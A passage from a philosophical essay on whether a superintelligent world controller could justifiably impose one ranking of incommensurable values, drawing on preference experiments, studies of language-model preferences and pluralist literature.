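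A range that stopped shrinking would be harder to interpret. There might be no ranking, "better" might be vague, or there might be a ranking that nobody can discover. A defender of the ignorance reading could also say that the judge needs more information. So this test could more easily support a ranking than show that there is none.

Agreement among separate judges would be some evidence of a ranking. If many well-informed judges started from different views and all ended up at 0.4, a ranking would be a natural explanation, but they might also have all learned from the same source. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that language models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Agreement among AI systems is therefore weaker evidence of a ranking than agreement among people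 who worked separately.

Lasting disagreement is no easier to interpret. Rabinowicz's account predicts it, because Ann and Ben can rationally weigh freedom differently. The ignorance reading also predicts it if the evidence is too thin to show which of them is wrong.

### Experiments with ordinary choosers

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested whether people respond to hard cases as philosophers expect. In one experiment, 99 people recruited online judged whether a successful career as a lawyer was better, worse, or neither better nor worse than one as an artist. They then made the same comparison with two extra holidays added to the legal career, and finally compared the legal career with and without the holidays. Another 97 people, also recruited online, answered three similar questions about working at either of two law firms.

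Of the 42 people who at first ranked neither law nor art above the other, 33 (79 per cent) kept their answer after the holidays were offered. For the two law firms, only 9 of 92 kept their answer, and 78 chose the firm with the holidays. A second experiment compared going out with friends to doing sports, with a dollar as the improvement. Of the people who had ranked neither activity higher, 60 per cent still ranked neither higher. When the choice was between two fitness clubs, 77 per cent chose the club that came with the improvement.

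So people treat hard cases differently from near-ties between similar options. Fewer people showed the full pattern behind the small improvement argument. Of the 33 people whom the holidays did not sway, 20 said that law was better with the holidays than without them. Those 20 are about a fifth of the original 99, but the case was not hard for more than half of the 99, who had a preference from the start.

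Messerli and Reuter think their data seem to refute Regan's view that a ranking always exists. That conclusion goes too far, because participants could not answer "I don't know". Someone who was sure that one career was better, but could not tell which, had no accurate answer and might well have picked "neither better nor worse", as people might about the two jars of coins.

Messerli and Reuter reply to this objection that people know well enough what an evening with friends or an hour of sport is like, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the results of the second experiment. They also doubt that ignorance of one's own preferences explains them, because they find it implausible that most people would still not know which option they preferred after one was improved. But a one-dollar improvement won't help someone see which of two evenings they prefer if their margin of error in comparing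 them is ten dollars.

The questions also asked people which option they would prefer, so even a perfect result would have measured their preferences, not the value of the options.

In a third experiment, Messerli and Reuter tested whether options in hard cases are incomparable or only roughly comparable. Of 155 people, 71 ranked neither law nor architecture higher. These 71 said how many extra holidays would persuade them to choose one of the two careers, and the average was about nine. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, only the holidays themselves could attract people, so those who cared most about holidays should need the fewest. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how much people cared about holidays and how many they needed, and concluded that the careers were roughly comparable. But people who care more about holidays should need fewer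 of them on nearly any view, since each day is worth more to them. The missing correlation is therefore just as puzzling if the careers are roughly comparable, and it may only mean that the answers were noisy.

A better experiment would offer "equally good", "neither, and not equal" and "I can't tell" as separate answers, and include comparisons whose answer is known to the experimenters but hidden from participants, such as the jars. Wang doubts that most people could use these answers reliably, because telling incommensurability from uncertainty takes careful conceptual work. The jars would at least show how often people answer "neither, and not equal" when they should answer "I can't tell".

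### What forced choices teach an AI

If someone asked a superintelligence whether a ranking was hidden or missing, the reliability of its answer would depend partly on how people had trained it. A common way of training language models gives nobody a chance to report that a ranking is missing.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe how developers train a model on people's preferences. The model writes two answers to a question, and a person has to pick the better one, even if she finds them incomparable. From many such choices, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then use its predictions to adjust the original model.

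Suppose she chooses between the two societies twice. She puts a weight of 0.4 on freedom the first time and 0.45 the second, so she picks the close-knit society and then the free one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that assumes she has a complete ranking will classify her as irrational. It treats her reversal as an error and tries to estimate the ranking behind it. This matters in practice because, in their model, an assistant that has no uncertainty about what a person wants, and models her as making errors, never does best by leaving the decision to her.

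The same thing happens with a group. If 60 of 100 people pick the close-knit society, the reward model will give it the higher score. Perhaps the close-knit society is slightly better and 40 people made a mistake. Perhaps people have different priorities and nobody made a mistake. Or perhaps they all saw no ranking and picked on a whim. The score is the same in each case, so a model trained on it may favour the close-knit society whether or not a ranking exists.

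Language models also learn from what philosophers have written about hard choices. If a chatbot said that neither society is better, this would not be strong evidence either, because it might only be repeating a common opinion. Wang similarly says that using language models to label hard choices would be a way of predicting what people tend to say.

Wang mainly criticises AI agents that decide by optimising, such as the software that plans a self-driving car's route. These agents can't recognise incommensurable options, a failure Wang calls the identification problem. An agent that adds up weighted scores always finds a winner or a tie, as Spizzirri pointed out about utility functions. An agent that lists the unbeaten options can't tell incommensurable options from equal ones either. Three apples and four oranges would stay on the list alongside one apple and seven oranges, whether the shopper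 was indifferent between the two bundles or found them incommensurable. Measuring how evenly an agent divides its choices doesn't help, because an even split could also come from uncertainty or a tie.

Wang sketches a possible solution based on work by Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury. The agent would contain several scoring models with slightly different weights. If they all scored the same option highest, the agent would prefer it, and if their rankings differed, it would report a hard choice. With weights of 0.4 and 0.45, for example, the models rank the original two societies differently. They still do after the free society's community score rises from 3 to 3.1, so the agent passes the small improvement test.

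This would be an improvement on an agent that always finds a winner, but it would not show whether a ranking is hidden or missing. Someone has to choose the weights, and these might be rationally permissible weights or guesses at a single correct weight that nobody knows. The scoring models' results would conflict in the same way in either case. Wang mentions the view that hard choices are hard only because of ignorance, but rejects it without argument.

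Allan McCay's *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* calls for models that recognise when they face incommensurable options, and suggests checking them with "a sort of Turing Test of incommensurability". In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. A similar test could show whether a model handles hard choices as thoughtful people do. But thoughtful people can't reliably tell a hidden ranking from a missing one, so a model could pass without being able to tell them apart.

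### What studies of language models have measured

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then looked for a single scale of value that would predict the choices.

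Larger models were more decisive and more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A single scale also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60 per cent of the time. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable.

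The study took decisiveness as a sign that preferences were complete, but a chooser could have either without the other. A chooser who had to answer "A" or "B" could be decisive without any view about which outcome was better, for example by following a habit learned in training. A chooser with complete preferences could be indifferent between many outcomes, and so might not be decisive.

One of the study's examples suggests a better test. OpenAI's GPT-4o always answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed "A" as expressing indifference. If that is right, the model should have chosen the money at $3,100. If it had still answered "A" at $3,100 and $3,500, it would have fitted the pattern of the small improvement argument. The study's method averages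 over both orders, so it records an even split whether the model is indifferent or has no ranking.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) later reports that several hidden orderings predict what models prefer better than a single scale does. A model with several orderings would be a little like Wang's jury, but its orderings might come from conflicting training data and have nothing to do with what reason permits.

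*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models handle preferences that contain ties or gaps, in tasks such as dividing resources or matching people with each other. The models often selected a solution that met a different standard from the one they had aimed at, and they did so more when the preferences had ties or gaps. When they picked from a list of ways to divide resources, they strongly favoured the one with the highest total welfare, which settles a conflict between people by adding up their welfare.

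A model's preferences might be perfectly complete and consistent yet reflect no knowledge of value. Reversing such a ranking leaves it just as complete and consistent, but the two rankings can't both be right. Mazeika and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The scale that produced this exchange rate fitted the model's choices well, but nobody would call the rate a moral discovery.

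Training can also change a model's preferences. In the same study, the researchers retrained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another model played six citizens for each question. That may be a reasonable way to reduce political bias. But if developers can replace a model's preferences this way, a settled preference is weak evidence of which option is better.

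### How much a report should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a ranking of the two societies exists, and a superintelligent judge reports that there is one. Forced choices have shaped this judge, so it reports a ranking in 99 per cent of cases that have one and in 95 per cent of cases that don't. In 200 comparisons, half of them with a ranking, it would report 99 rankings that exist and 95 that don't. Only 99 of its 194 reports would be correct, so that person's confidence should rise from 50 per cent to about 51.

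A judge that reports a ranking in 90 per cent of the cases that have one and 10 per cent of the cases that don't would be much more useful, even though it misses more real rankings. If it reports a ranking, her confidence that there is one should rise to 90 per cent.

| How often the judge reports a ranking | Chance of a ranking after it reports one | Chance of a ranking after it reports none |
|---|---|---|
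| 99% if one exists, 95% if not | 51% | 17% |
| 90% if one exists, 10% if not | 90% | 10% |

If the judge that nearly always finds a ranking ever failed to find one, her confidence that a ranking exists should fall to about 17 per cent. Asking more judges of the same kind would help only if their errors were independent. Ten independent reports of a ranking would raise her confidence to about 60 per cent, but ten copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake.

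To use these figures, she would need to know the judge's error rates. Cases with a ranking are easy to find, because people can count the coins in the jars afterwards, but cases that certainly have none are much harder to find, since philosophers disagree about whether any exist. Researchers could define an incomplete ordering, for example by stipulating that one society beats another only if it scores higher on both freedom and community, and then see whether the judge noticed the gaps. If it did, that would show it could report gaps in a defined ordering, but it might still invent rankings when asked about value itself.

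A superintelligence could also give its reasons, which people could assess without relying on its record. General arguments seem the most promising, such as a better version of Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's argument from the logic of comparative words, or a clear refutation of it. An argument that the correct weight on freedom is 0.4 would be much harder to assess, because people have no firm judgments near the switching point to check it against.

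## How many hard comparisons better knowledge would settle

People may be unable to rank some pairs of options because they know too little, and others because the goods involved have no ranking. If so, a superintelligence would settle some of the comparisons we can't make, and the objection to a value-setter would apply only to the rest. The objection's strength would then depend on how many comparisons remain and how much they matter.

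### Narrowing the range of weights

The earlier weighted sum shows how this could happen. A society's overall value is wX + (1 − w)Y, where X is its score for freedom, Y its score for community and w the weight on freedom. Suppose a range of weights is acceptable, and one society is better than another only if it has the higher value at every weight in the range. The range may come from ignorance, from reasonable differences in weighting or from the vagueness of "better", and the arithmetic is the same in each case.

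Suppose freedom has weight w, community has weight 1 − w, and any w from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable. Society A scores 8 for freedom and 3 for community, and society B scores 4 and 8. If w is 0.3, A totals 4.5 and B totals 6.8. If w is 0.7, A totals 6.5 and B totals 5.2. A and B are therefore unranked, because some acceptable weights put A higher and others put B higher. A is four points ahead on freedom and B is five ahead on community, so A totals more only when 4w exceeds 5(1 − w), which requires w to be above 5/9, or about 0.56.

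Now suppose people learn more. Perhaps weights near 0.3 appealed only to people who had never seen what happens to someone trapped in a community she hates, and weights near 0.7 only to people who had never seen how lonely old age can be. If learning this narrows the acceptable range to 0.45–0.55, B wins at every weight in it, though only narrowly at 0.55, where it scores 5.8 to A's 5.75.

Other pairs stay open. Society C scores 7 and 4, and society D scores 4 and 7, so they tie when w is 0.5, in the middle of the narrower range. If C improves to 7.2 and 4.2, the tie moves to about 0.47, which is still inside the range. C and D therefore fit the pattern of the small improvement argument even after people have learned a great deal. They stop fitting it once the range is narrow enough to exclude either tie. In the extreme case, only one value of w is correct. If it is 0.48, D beats C by 5.56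 to 5.44, and the improved C beats D by 5.64 to 5.56.

| Comparison | Weights from 0.3 to 0.7 | Weights from 0.45 to 0.55 | Weight of exactly 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 3) and B (4, 8) | Unranked | B is better | B is better |
| C (7, 4) and D (4, 7) | Unranked | Unranked | D is better |
| Improved C (7.2, 4.2) and D (4, 7) | Unranked | Unranked | Improved C is better |

If curable ignorance explained every hard case, better knowledge would eventually settle them all, as in the last column. If it explained only some of them, better knowledge would settle those and leave the rest, as in the middle column.

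If the switching points of hard cases were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, narrowing the range to 0.45–0.55 would settle three-quarters of the cases. But the switching points of the choices people end up arguing about may cluster near the middle of the range, where extra knowledge helps least. When a proposal is plainly too weak on community, its supporters usually amend it until it is a serious rival to the alternatives.

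Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that some hard cases must always remain, and the argument doesn't rely on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Adding one dollar to a career's salary can't take it from worse than a very different career to better, though adding enough dollars can. So at some salary in between, the first career must be neither worse nor better. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the first one worse and fifty cents more would make it better, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart.

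Chang recognises that this argument resembles the sorites paradox and defends it separately against that charge. But even if the argument works, it guarantees very few hard cases. When the weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, both of C's scores have to rise by 2.4 points to take it from clearly worse than D to clearly better. When they run from 0.45 to 0.55, a rise of 0.6 is enough. If a dollar were worth a thousandth of a point, the acceptable weights could shrink to a range 0.0002 wide, and one dollar would still never take C from clearly worse to clearly better. Almost every comparison that people now find hard would then have an answer.

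### Where pluralists would reject the model

The model makes several assumptions that a pluralist need not accept, including that a point of freedom is worth a fixed number of points of community, given by the weight w. Chang distinguishes two ways of denying this. On the weaker view, no single unit measures every value, though some pairs of values may share one. On the stronger view, no two values share a unit, so there is no rate at which one makes up for the other, and w has no meaning. Aristotle held the weaker view, but hinted that a stipulated currency might still measure goods well enough for practical purposes. A controller could likewise stipulate w, as long as it did not treat the number as something it had discovered.

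The model also can't represent every kind of priority. Some philosophers think that one good outranks any amount of another, but only above a threshold. In one of Chang's examples, a great deal of chocolate might be worth more than the use of a little finger, while no amount of it could be worth more than the use of a big toe. With any weight between 0 and 1, the model implies that enough chocolate would be worth more than the use of the toe. This gap doesn't help the objection much, because thresholds of this kind still produce rankings.

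A more serious omission is how community is distributed within each society, since each society gets only one score for it. The philosopher John Rawls held that one person's benefit cannot compensate for another's hardship. A society where half the people are very close and the other half are alone could have the same score as one where everybody has a few friends, but many people would refuse to treat the two alike.

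Finally, the model gives freedom the same weight in every choice. Chang doubts that values have a fixed order of importance. An emergency room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day, but works sixteen and eats well, has not misjudged the value of life, even though life seems plainly more important than the pleasure of a good meal. Her choice turns on how to live as a whole, which calls for a balance. If Chang is right, freedom might deserve one weight in decisions about schools and another in decisions about housing. A value-setter would then have to learn many weights, and learning one might not help it much with the others.

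The central idea still holds under most of these changes, because it requires only a set of acceptable rankings, whatever their source. One option is better than another if every acceptable ranking places it higher. The philosopher Isaac Levi held a related view. As Chang describes it, "better", "worse" and "equally good" all remain admissible when the relevant considerations conflict and nothing resolves the conflict. On any such view, a superintelligence would settle hard cases by showing that some of the rankings were mistaken.

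### Trivial and outstanding goods

People can already rule out many rankings. Chang calls a comparison "nominal–notable" when it is between a pitiful example of one kind of thing and a superb example of another. One such comparison is between Mozart and Talentlessi, the very bad sculptor at the end of her chaining argument. She uses these comparisons to argue against the idea that some goods come from spheres so different that no example of one could be better than an example of the other.

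Talentlessi may be worse than Mozart in every quality that makes someone creative, so ranking them may not require weighing one quality against another. A better test gives each option something the other lacks. Abolishing serfdom gives people a great deal of freedom, while keeping it might make the village festival slightly better attended. Almost everyone would say that abolition is better overall, even though the festival is a real good that helps hold the village together. A large good of community can also outweigh a small freedom. People would do better to keep all the neighbours who would look after them when they were ill than to gain the freedom to paint their front doors any colour.

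Suppose that in the model abolition adds nine points of freedom and the festival adds one point of community. Abolition is then better if the weight on freedom is above 0.1. If the neighbours are worth nine points of community and the choice of paint is worth one point of freedom, keeping the neighbours is better if that weight is below 0.9. Together these judgments leave a very wide range, from 0.1 to 0.9. Confident judgments about less lopsided choices would narrow it. If people were confident at three points against one in each direction, the range would be 0.25 to 0.75. Their hard cases begin at the ratio where they stop being confident.

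Nominal–notable comparisons therefore refute the claim that different goods can never be ranked, but a pluralist can accept all of these comparisons and still say that C and D have no ranking. Chang went further in her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), arguing that no two bearers of value are incomparable. But this would not reduce the number of hard cases, because she thinks that many of the options in them are on a par.

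### Whether the remaining cases would matter

Philosophers disagree about how common incomparability is. Some, as Chang reports, find it everywhere, from hairstyles and breakfasts to careers and marriages, while others think it is rare or does not exist. For a world controller, the number of unranked pairs matters less than which pairs they are. If all of them were like the coffee and the tea, the controller could let people choose for themselves, and the objection would have little force.

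Chang considers a sceptic who takes roughly this position. The sceptic concedes that some comparisons of taste stay open even when one option is slightly improved, because the taster has authority over the answer. But the sceptic holds that a ranking exists in every case that matters, such as which way of distributing goods is most just.

Missing rankings need not occur mainly in the least important choices, even though the evidence for them may well be strongest there. Two societies differ in many more ways than two drinks do, so it would be odd if the drinks had no ranking and the societies always had one. The sceptic needs some reason to think that important goods are more likely to have a ranking than trivial ones, and the fact that people have less authority over important goods is not such a reason.

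A better argument that the remaining cases would matter less starts from the fact that a controller could usually consider mixtures of two societies, so it would rarely have to choose between just those two. Suppose the possible societies lie on the curve X² + Y² = 100, where X is freedom and Y is community, each between 0 and 10. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the societies that no other beats run from about (3.9, 9.2) to (9.2, 3.9). With weights from 0.45 to 0.55, they run only from about (6.3, 7.7) to (7.7, 6.3). There are still infinitely many societies in this narrower range, and none can be ranked against another, but they are much more alike.

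Better knowledge also reduces the possible loss. If the correct weight were 0.3 and the controller built the society that was best for a weight of 0.7, it would lose about 28 per cent of the value it could have achieved. If the correct weight were 0.45 and it built the society that was best for 0.55, it would lose about 2 per cent. A controller that knew a good deal about value could therefore get close to the best result without finding the correct weight, if there is one.

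But this works only if the goods can be combined in any proportion, and many can't be. Children either grow up speaking their grandparents' language at home or they don't. A religious order that members can leave whenever they like is a different institution from one they join for life, and a compromise might have the advantages of neither. When the middle of the curve is missing, the choice may be only between C and D.

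In that choice, the two societies are close in overall value, differing by at most 0.3 points on every weight from 0.45 to 0.55. But people in C have three more points of freedom than people in D and three fewer points of community, so their lives are very different. Someone who cares only about the total could say that neither choice would be a big mistake. A pluralist would answer that people stand to lose freedom or community, rather than overall value. I think both are right, and that the cases better knowledge left unsettled would include some important ones, though probably far fewer than people face now.

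### Queloz on whether truths about value fit together

All this assumes that a more intelligent mind would know more about value. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz gives a reason to doubt it in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025). The article starts from Dario Amodei's remark about how language models could learn the truth from incomplete and partly wrong text. Amodei said that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", and that lies do not fit into it.

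Queloz calls truths systematic if they are consistent, meaning that none contradicts another, and coherent, meaning that they support each other well enough for us to infer some from the rest. An example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher shows why this is useful. Someone has a list of facts about a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single X, including that the X is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. If she loses the fact that the X is not in the right-hand column, she can work it out from the others.

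Systematic truths also help correct errors. A detective may at first believe several witnesses who have agreed on a false story, but their story will probably eventually contradict something the detective knows to be true. A language model could in principle use the same two methods to fill gaps and correct mistakes in its training data, although Queloz thinks current training methods make only limited use of this.

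Truths about value may not form a web like this. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one of them is false, but Queloz thinks that conflicting beliefs about value can both be true. Suppose honesty gives someone a reason to tell a friend that her novel is bad, and kindness gives him a reason not to. If he decides to be kind, he still has a reason to be honest, and he may regret having misled her.

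Queloz also quotes David Wiggins and Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1978 that in moral philosophy "there is no question of a secret axiological ordering principle", meaning a hidden principle that ranks values. Wiggins and Williams thought that ethics had no deeper level of reality like the one chemists can look for beneath what they observe. The history of our values supports this view, since they come from many traditions and it would be surprising if they had combined into a neat system by accident.

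If this is right, a model that is missing some truth about value may be unable to infer it from the truths it has. Making its data consistent may also do harm, because that would remove real conflicts. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that lists the values bearing on a situation and whether each supports or opposes an action. It can remind people of considerations they have overlooked, but it is no better able to go beyond its data. In mathematics, where truths do fit together, AI systems and people working with them have solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

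A follow-up article, *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), argues that the lack of system limits all AI advisers, whether developers tailor them to one user or design them for everyone. Queloz also thinks that some practical decisions are essentially the chooser's own, but that is separate from whether an AI could know how goods compare.

### What a mind could infer without a complete system

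The best reply to Queloz is that values can conflict without the truths about them conflicting. "Honesty counts in favour of telling her" and "kindness counts against telling her" can both be true, just as a suitcase can be both light and ugly. They would contradict each other only if each were a verdict on what to do overall. Regret does not show that these truths conflict, because people can rationally regret a loss even when one option was better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

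Truths about value can also support inferences without forming a complete system. In the model, judgments about other pairs narrow the range of weights enough to show that B is better than A, so nobody has to compare the two directly. This fills a gap in the same way as in the noughts-and-crosses grid, even though C and D remain unranked. Queloz accepts something similar about science, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright sees as a patchwork of models with a good deal of order inside each patch. Queloz replies that all the scientific patches describe one material world, and that values have nothing equivalent. But to fill a gap inside one patch, a mind needs only the order inside that patch.

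Even if Wiggins and Williams are right that ethics has no deeper level, a great deal could still be hidden from us, because the consequences of what we already believe can be hard to find. A superintelligence would be very good at finding them.

I think this reply succeeds against the strongest version of Queloz's conclusion, that a model would be stuck with the values in its data. But it does not show that inference would lead a superintelligence to a single weight. Suppose someone judges A better than B when the question is about housing, and D better than the improved C when it is about schools. The first judgment requires a weight on freedom above 0.56, and the second requires a weight below 0.47. An AI that assumed one weight for everything would treat at least one of these judgments as an error and might discard it, even though both are correct if freedom matters more in housing than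 in schools.

Mathematicians can catch mistakes like this with a proof checker such as Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean certificate. No program can certify that two moral judgments call for the same weight, so a superintelligence would have to decide whether they do by making further judgments or relying on ours.

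A superintelligence would have other ways to learn, and in the preprint of the article Queloz allows that models may yet find some. It could interview people who had lived in both kinds of society, follow them for decades and ask them about choices that nobody has thought of before. Their answers would give it many more judgments and would probably correct many that rest on ignorance of what a way of life is like. It would therefore probably settle many pairs like A and B, where the answer changes near the edge of the range. More interviews would help with pairs like C and D only if the people it interviewed had reliable views about choices that are almost evenly balanced.

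## Which reading of incommensurability the objection needs

A pluralist does not have to prove that C and D have no ranking. If they had one that no controller could ever discover, a superintelligence would be just as unable to tell people which society was better. So the objection may need less than the value reading. It runs as follows:

1. A single controller has to choose between important social arrangements that are incommensurable.
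2. When arrangements are incommensurable, no knowledge gives the controller sufficient reason to impose one ranking of them.
3. A value-setter imposes one ranking.
4. Imposing a ranking without sufficient reason is a serious wrong or causes a serious loss.
5. Therefore a value-setter does serious wrong or causes serious loss.

"Sufficient reason" here means enough reason, drawn from the worth of the goods, to make everyone live by the ranking. Other reasons for settling a question, such as keeping the peace, do not count.

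### General rules and particular cases

Premise 1 concerns particular arrangements, whereas pluralists often make claims about goods in general. In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) answer the political theorist George Crowder, who had argued that if pluralism is true, reason does not determine how to choose between values. They think reason obviously doesn't require one value to prevail in every conflict, but that it can obviously help decide at least some particular conflicts. For example, justice should often prevail over loyalty, but sometimes loyalty matters more, and reasonable people can discuss which matters more in a given case and may come to agree.

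This counts against a value-setter that applies one fixed rule everywhere, but a superintelligence could judge case by case and take circumstances into account when ranking whole societies. If it could find the right answer in every case, Berlin's and Williams's arguments would not count against it. The objection works only if some important cases stay open even after careful judgment of their circumstances, as the choice between C and D may.

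### The premises on four readings

If the ranking of C and D is discoverable, premise 1 is false, because one society is better or they are exactly equal. A controller that learned that the correct weight on freedom was 0.48 would know that D was better. D's lead might still be too small to act on, since it is only 0.12 points out of about 5.5 and rebuilding a society has drawbacks. But a controller that knew how goods compare could weigh those drawbacks too.

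If the ranking is real but unknowable, premise 1 is still false, because incommensurable options have no ranking. The controller can't learn which society is better, but it can estimate the odds. In the earlier example, if every weight from 1/3 to 1/2 is equally likely, the close-knit society has about a 57 per cent chance of being better. Averaged over those weights, it is worth about 5.58 points and the free society 5.5. This gives the controller some reason to choose the close-knit society, but very little reason to make everyone live in it. If the odds were 99 to 1 and more were at stake, the controller might well have sufficient reason to do so. Premise 2 therefore extends to unknowable rankings only when the controller remains in real doubt about which society is better.

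If the comparison is indeterminate, premise 1 is not true either, because it is not false that one society is better. Even with complete knowledge, the controller would have no basis for ranking the societies. If epistemicism is the right theory of vagueness, however, there is a correct ranking, and the case belongs with the unknowable rankings.

Premise 1 is true as it stands only when the goods themselves leave the societies unranked. This condition covers both incomparability and Chang's parity. The controller might still be justified in building either society, since on the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximization, a choice is justified if no alternative is better. But this justification applies equally to both societies, so it gives no reason to rank one above the other.

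| Reading | Are C and D incommensurable? | Could knowledge of value justify imposing a ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking discoverable | No | Yes |
| Ranking real but unknowable | No | Only if the odds strongly favour one society |
| Indeterminate | Not true that they are | No |
| No ranking because of the goods | Yes | No |

Premise 3 is true on all four readings because it follows from the definition of a value-setter. It would not apply to a controller that let people sort themselves into both societies. Premise 4 needs its own moral argument, whichever reading is correct. In *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism* (2009), for example, Richard Arneson denies that incommensurability creates any presumption in favour of letting people choose freely.

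### A weaker first premise

Moral knowledge could defeat the objection only on the first reading in the table. On the other three, the controller could learn everything it is able to learn and still be unable to justify the ranking. A pluralist can therefore replace premise 1 with the weaker claim that a single controller has to choose between important social arrangements whose ranking it could not settle with any knowledge available to it. Premise 2 then has to cover all such cases. A comparison counts as settled if the controller could be nearly certain of the answer, even without proof.

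The weaker premise, that no available knowledge would settle how C and D compare, is much easier to defend than the stronger one, that they are incommensurable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the ranking of C and D is discoverable, and a 20 per cent chance of each of the other three readings. She should give the stronger premise a 20 per cent chance and the weaker one a 60 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but the weaker premise can never be less likely than the stronger one, because it is true whenever C and D have no ranking.

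The weaker premise also lets people who disagree about value make the same objection. In *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism*, Baltzly (2014) sorts views about the good life by how they explain lasting disagreement among reasonable people. Exclusivists think that at most one conception of the good life is right. Pluralists think that several are equally valid. Sceptics allow that there may be a fact about how to live but think people cannot know it. A sceptic who thinks that no superintelligence could know it either can accept the weaker premise without becoming a pluralist. Nihilists, who think every conception of the good life is mistaken, could accept the premise too, but would struggle to explain why anyone loses anything important when a controller picks the wrong society.

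An answer the controller "could have" may still be unavailable when it chooses, for example if it has to decide this year and finding the answer would take a century of research. But an objection based on that delay would no longer apply once the research was done, and the controller could answer it by waiting. The objection lasts only if some important comparisons would stay unresolved however long the controller studied them.

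Someone might complain that the pluralist has changed the subject, since every government faces uncertainty. Health officials, for example, approve medicines without being certain they are safe, and few people think this wrongs anyone. But officials can withdraw a medicine when patients fall ill. If a controller with lasting power imposes the worse society because it gives freedom slightly too much or too little weight, later events might never reveal the error, and nobody else has the power to reverse it. The pluralist's objection also applies to human governments that impose a way of life, but less forcefully, because voters can replace them and people can sometimes leave.

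### A dilemma about mistakes

Even without the strong premise, the objection has to explain what the controller would be doing wrong. If one of the two societies is better, the controller might choose the worse one, but a wiser controller would be less likely to. The danger of error then looks like a reason to want a wiser controller. If neither is better, neither choice would be a mistake, and it is unclear what anyone could complain about.

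The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer sees a similar split over moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer suggests that moral realists may feel more comfortable in a superintelligence's hands, because it is more likely than they are to discover these facts. People who reject moral realism have less reason for comfort. Conitzer adds that even a realist might not welcome what the superintelligence discovered, for instance that the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards.

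The dispute about goods does not quite divide moral realists from anti-realists, though. Parfit believed in objective truths about value and still thought that many comparisons were imprecise. A realist of that kind would expect a superintelligence to find the truth about C and D and report that neither was better.

People's grounds for complaint depend on which reading is correct. Suppose first that the ranking is discoverable and the controller has found it. People can't complain that the controller lacks a reason for its ranking, but they can still ask what entitles it to rule. The philosopher David Estlund, in Cato Unbound (2006), calls the step from knowing best to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, he argues, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to govern everyone just by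 finding out whether Catholicism was true.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", when true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a reasonable point against anyone who thinks numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund's test is whether a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, even if many of them hold mistaken views. A superintelligence might do better on this test than Catholics or economists, because people of every outlook might agree that it was wiser than they were. Yet they could accept this about physics or medicine and still doubt that it knew how much freedom was worth. Estlund's complaint is serious, but it would apply equally if every good had a place in one known ranking, so it does not depend on incommensurability.

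If the ranking is real but unknowable, even a superintelligence could not know it, however much it knew about other questions. People could complain that the controller was gambling with their way of life at close to even odds, when it did not have to commit everyone to the same society.

In an indeterminate case, the controller has not definitely chosen the worse society, but it can't truthfully claim to have avoided doing so either. If it announces a ranking, it is stipulating what "better" will mean. People who lost their communities could object that it had presented its choice of definition as a discovery about their lives.

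If C and D cannot be ranked, it is a mistake to rank D above C but not to build D. The dilemma omits this distinction. Someone can reasonably choose the clarinet over the law without believing that music is the better career, and she is mistaken only if she also believes that. Similarly, a value-setter would be saying something false if it told the people of C that their society was worth less. It could avoid the falsehood by admitting that it had to pick one. The people of C might then ask why it had to pick for them, which is a complaint about who decides rather than about what anyone knows.

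So knowledge gives the controller the reason it lacked only when the controller can discover the ranking. People can have a complaint even if the choice of society isn't a mistake, but their complaint then depends much more on premise 4.

### Keeping several ways of life as a hedge

Someone who accepts the ignorance reading can still oppose a value-setter on practical grounds. People who do not know which values are right can continue to live by several, both to avoid relying entirely on one and to learn from the results.

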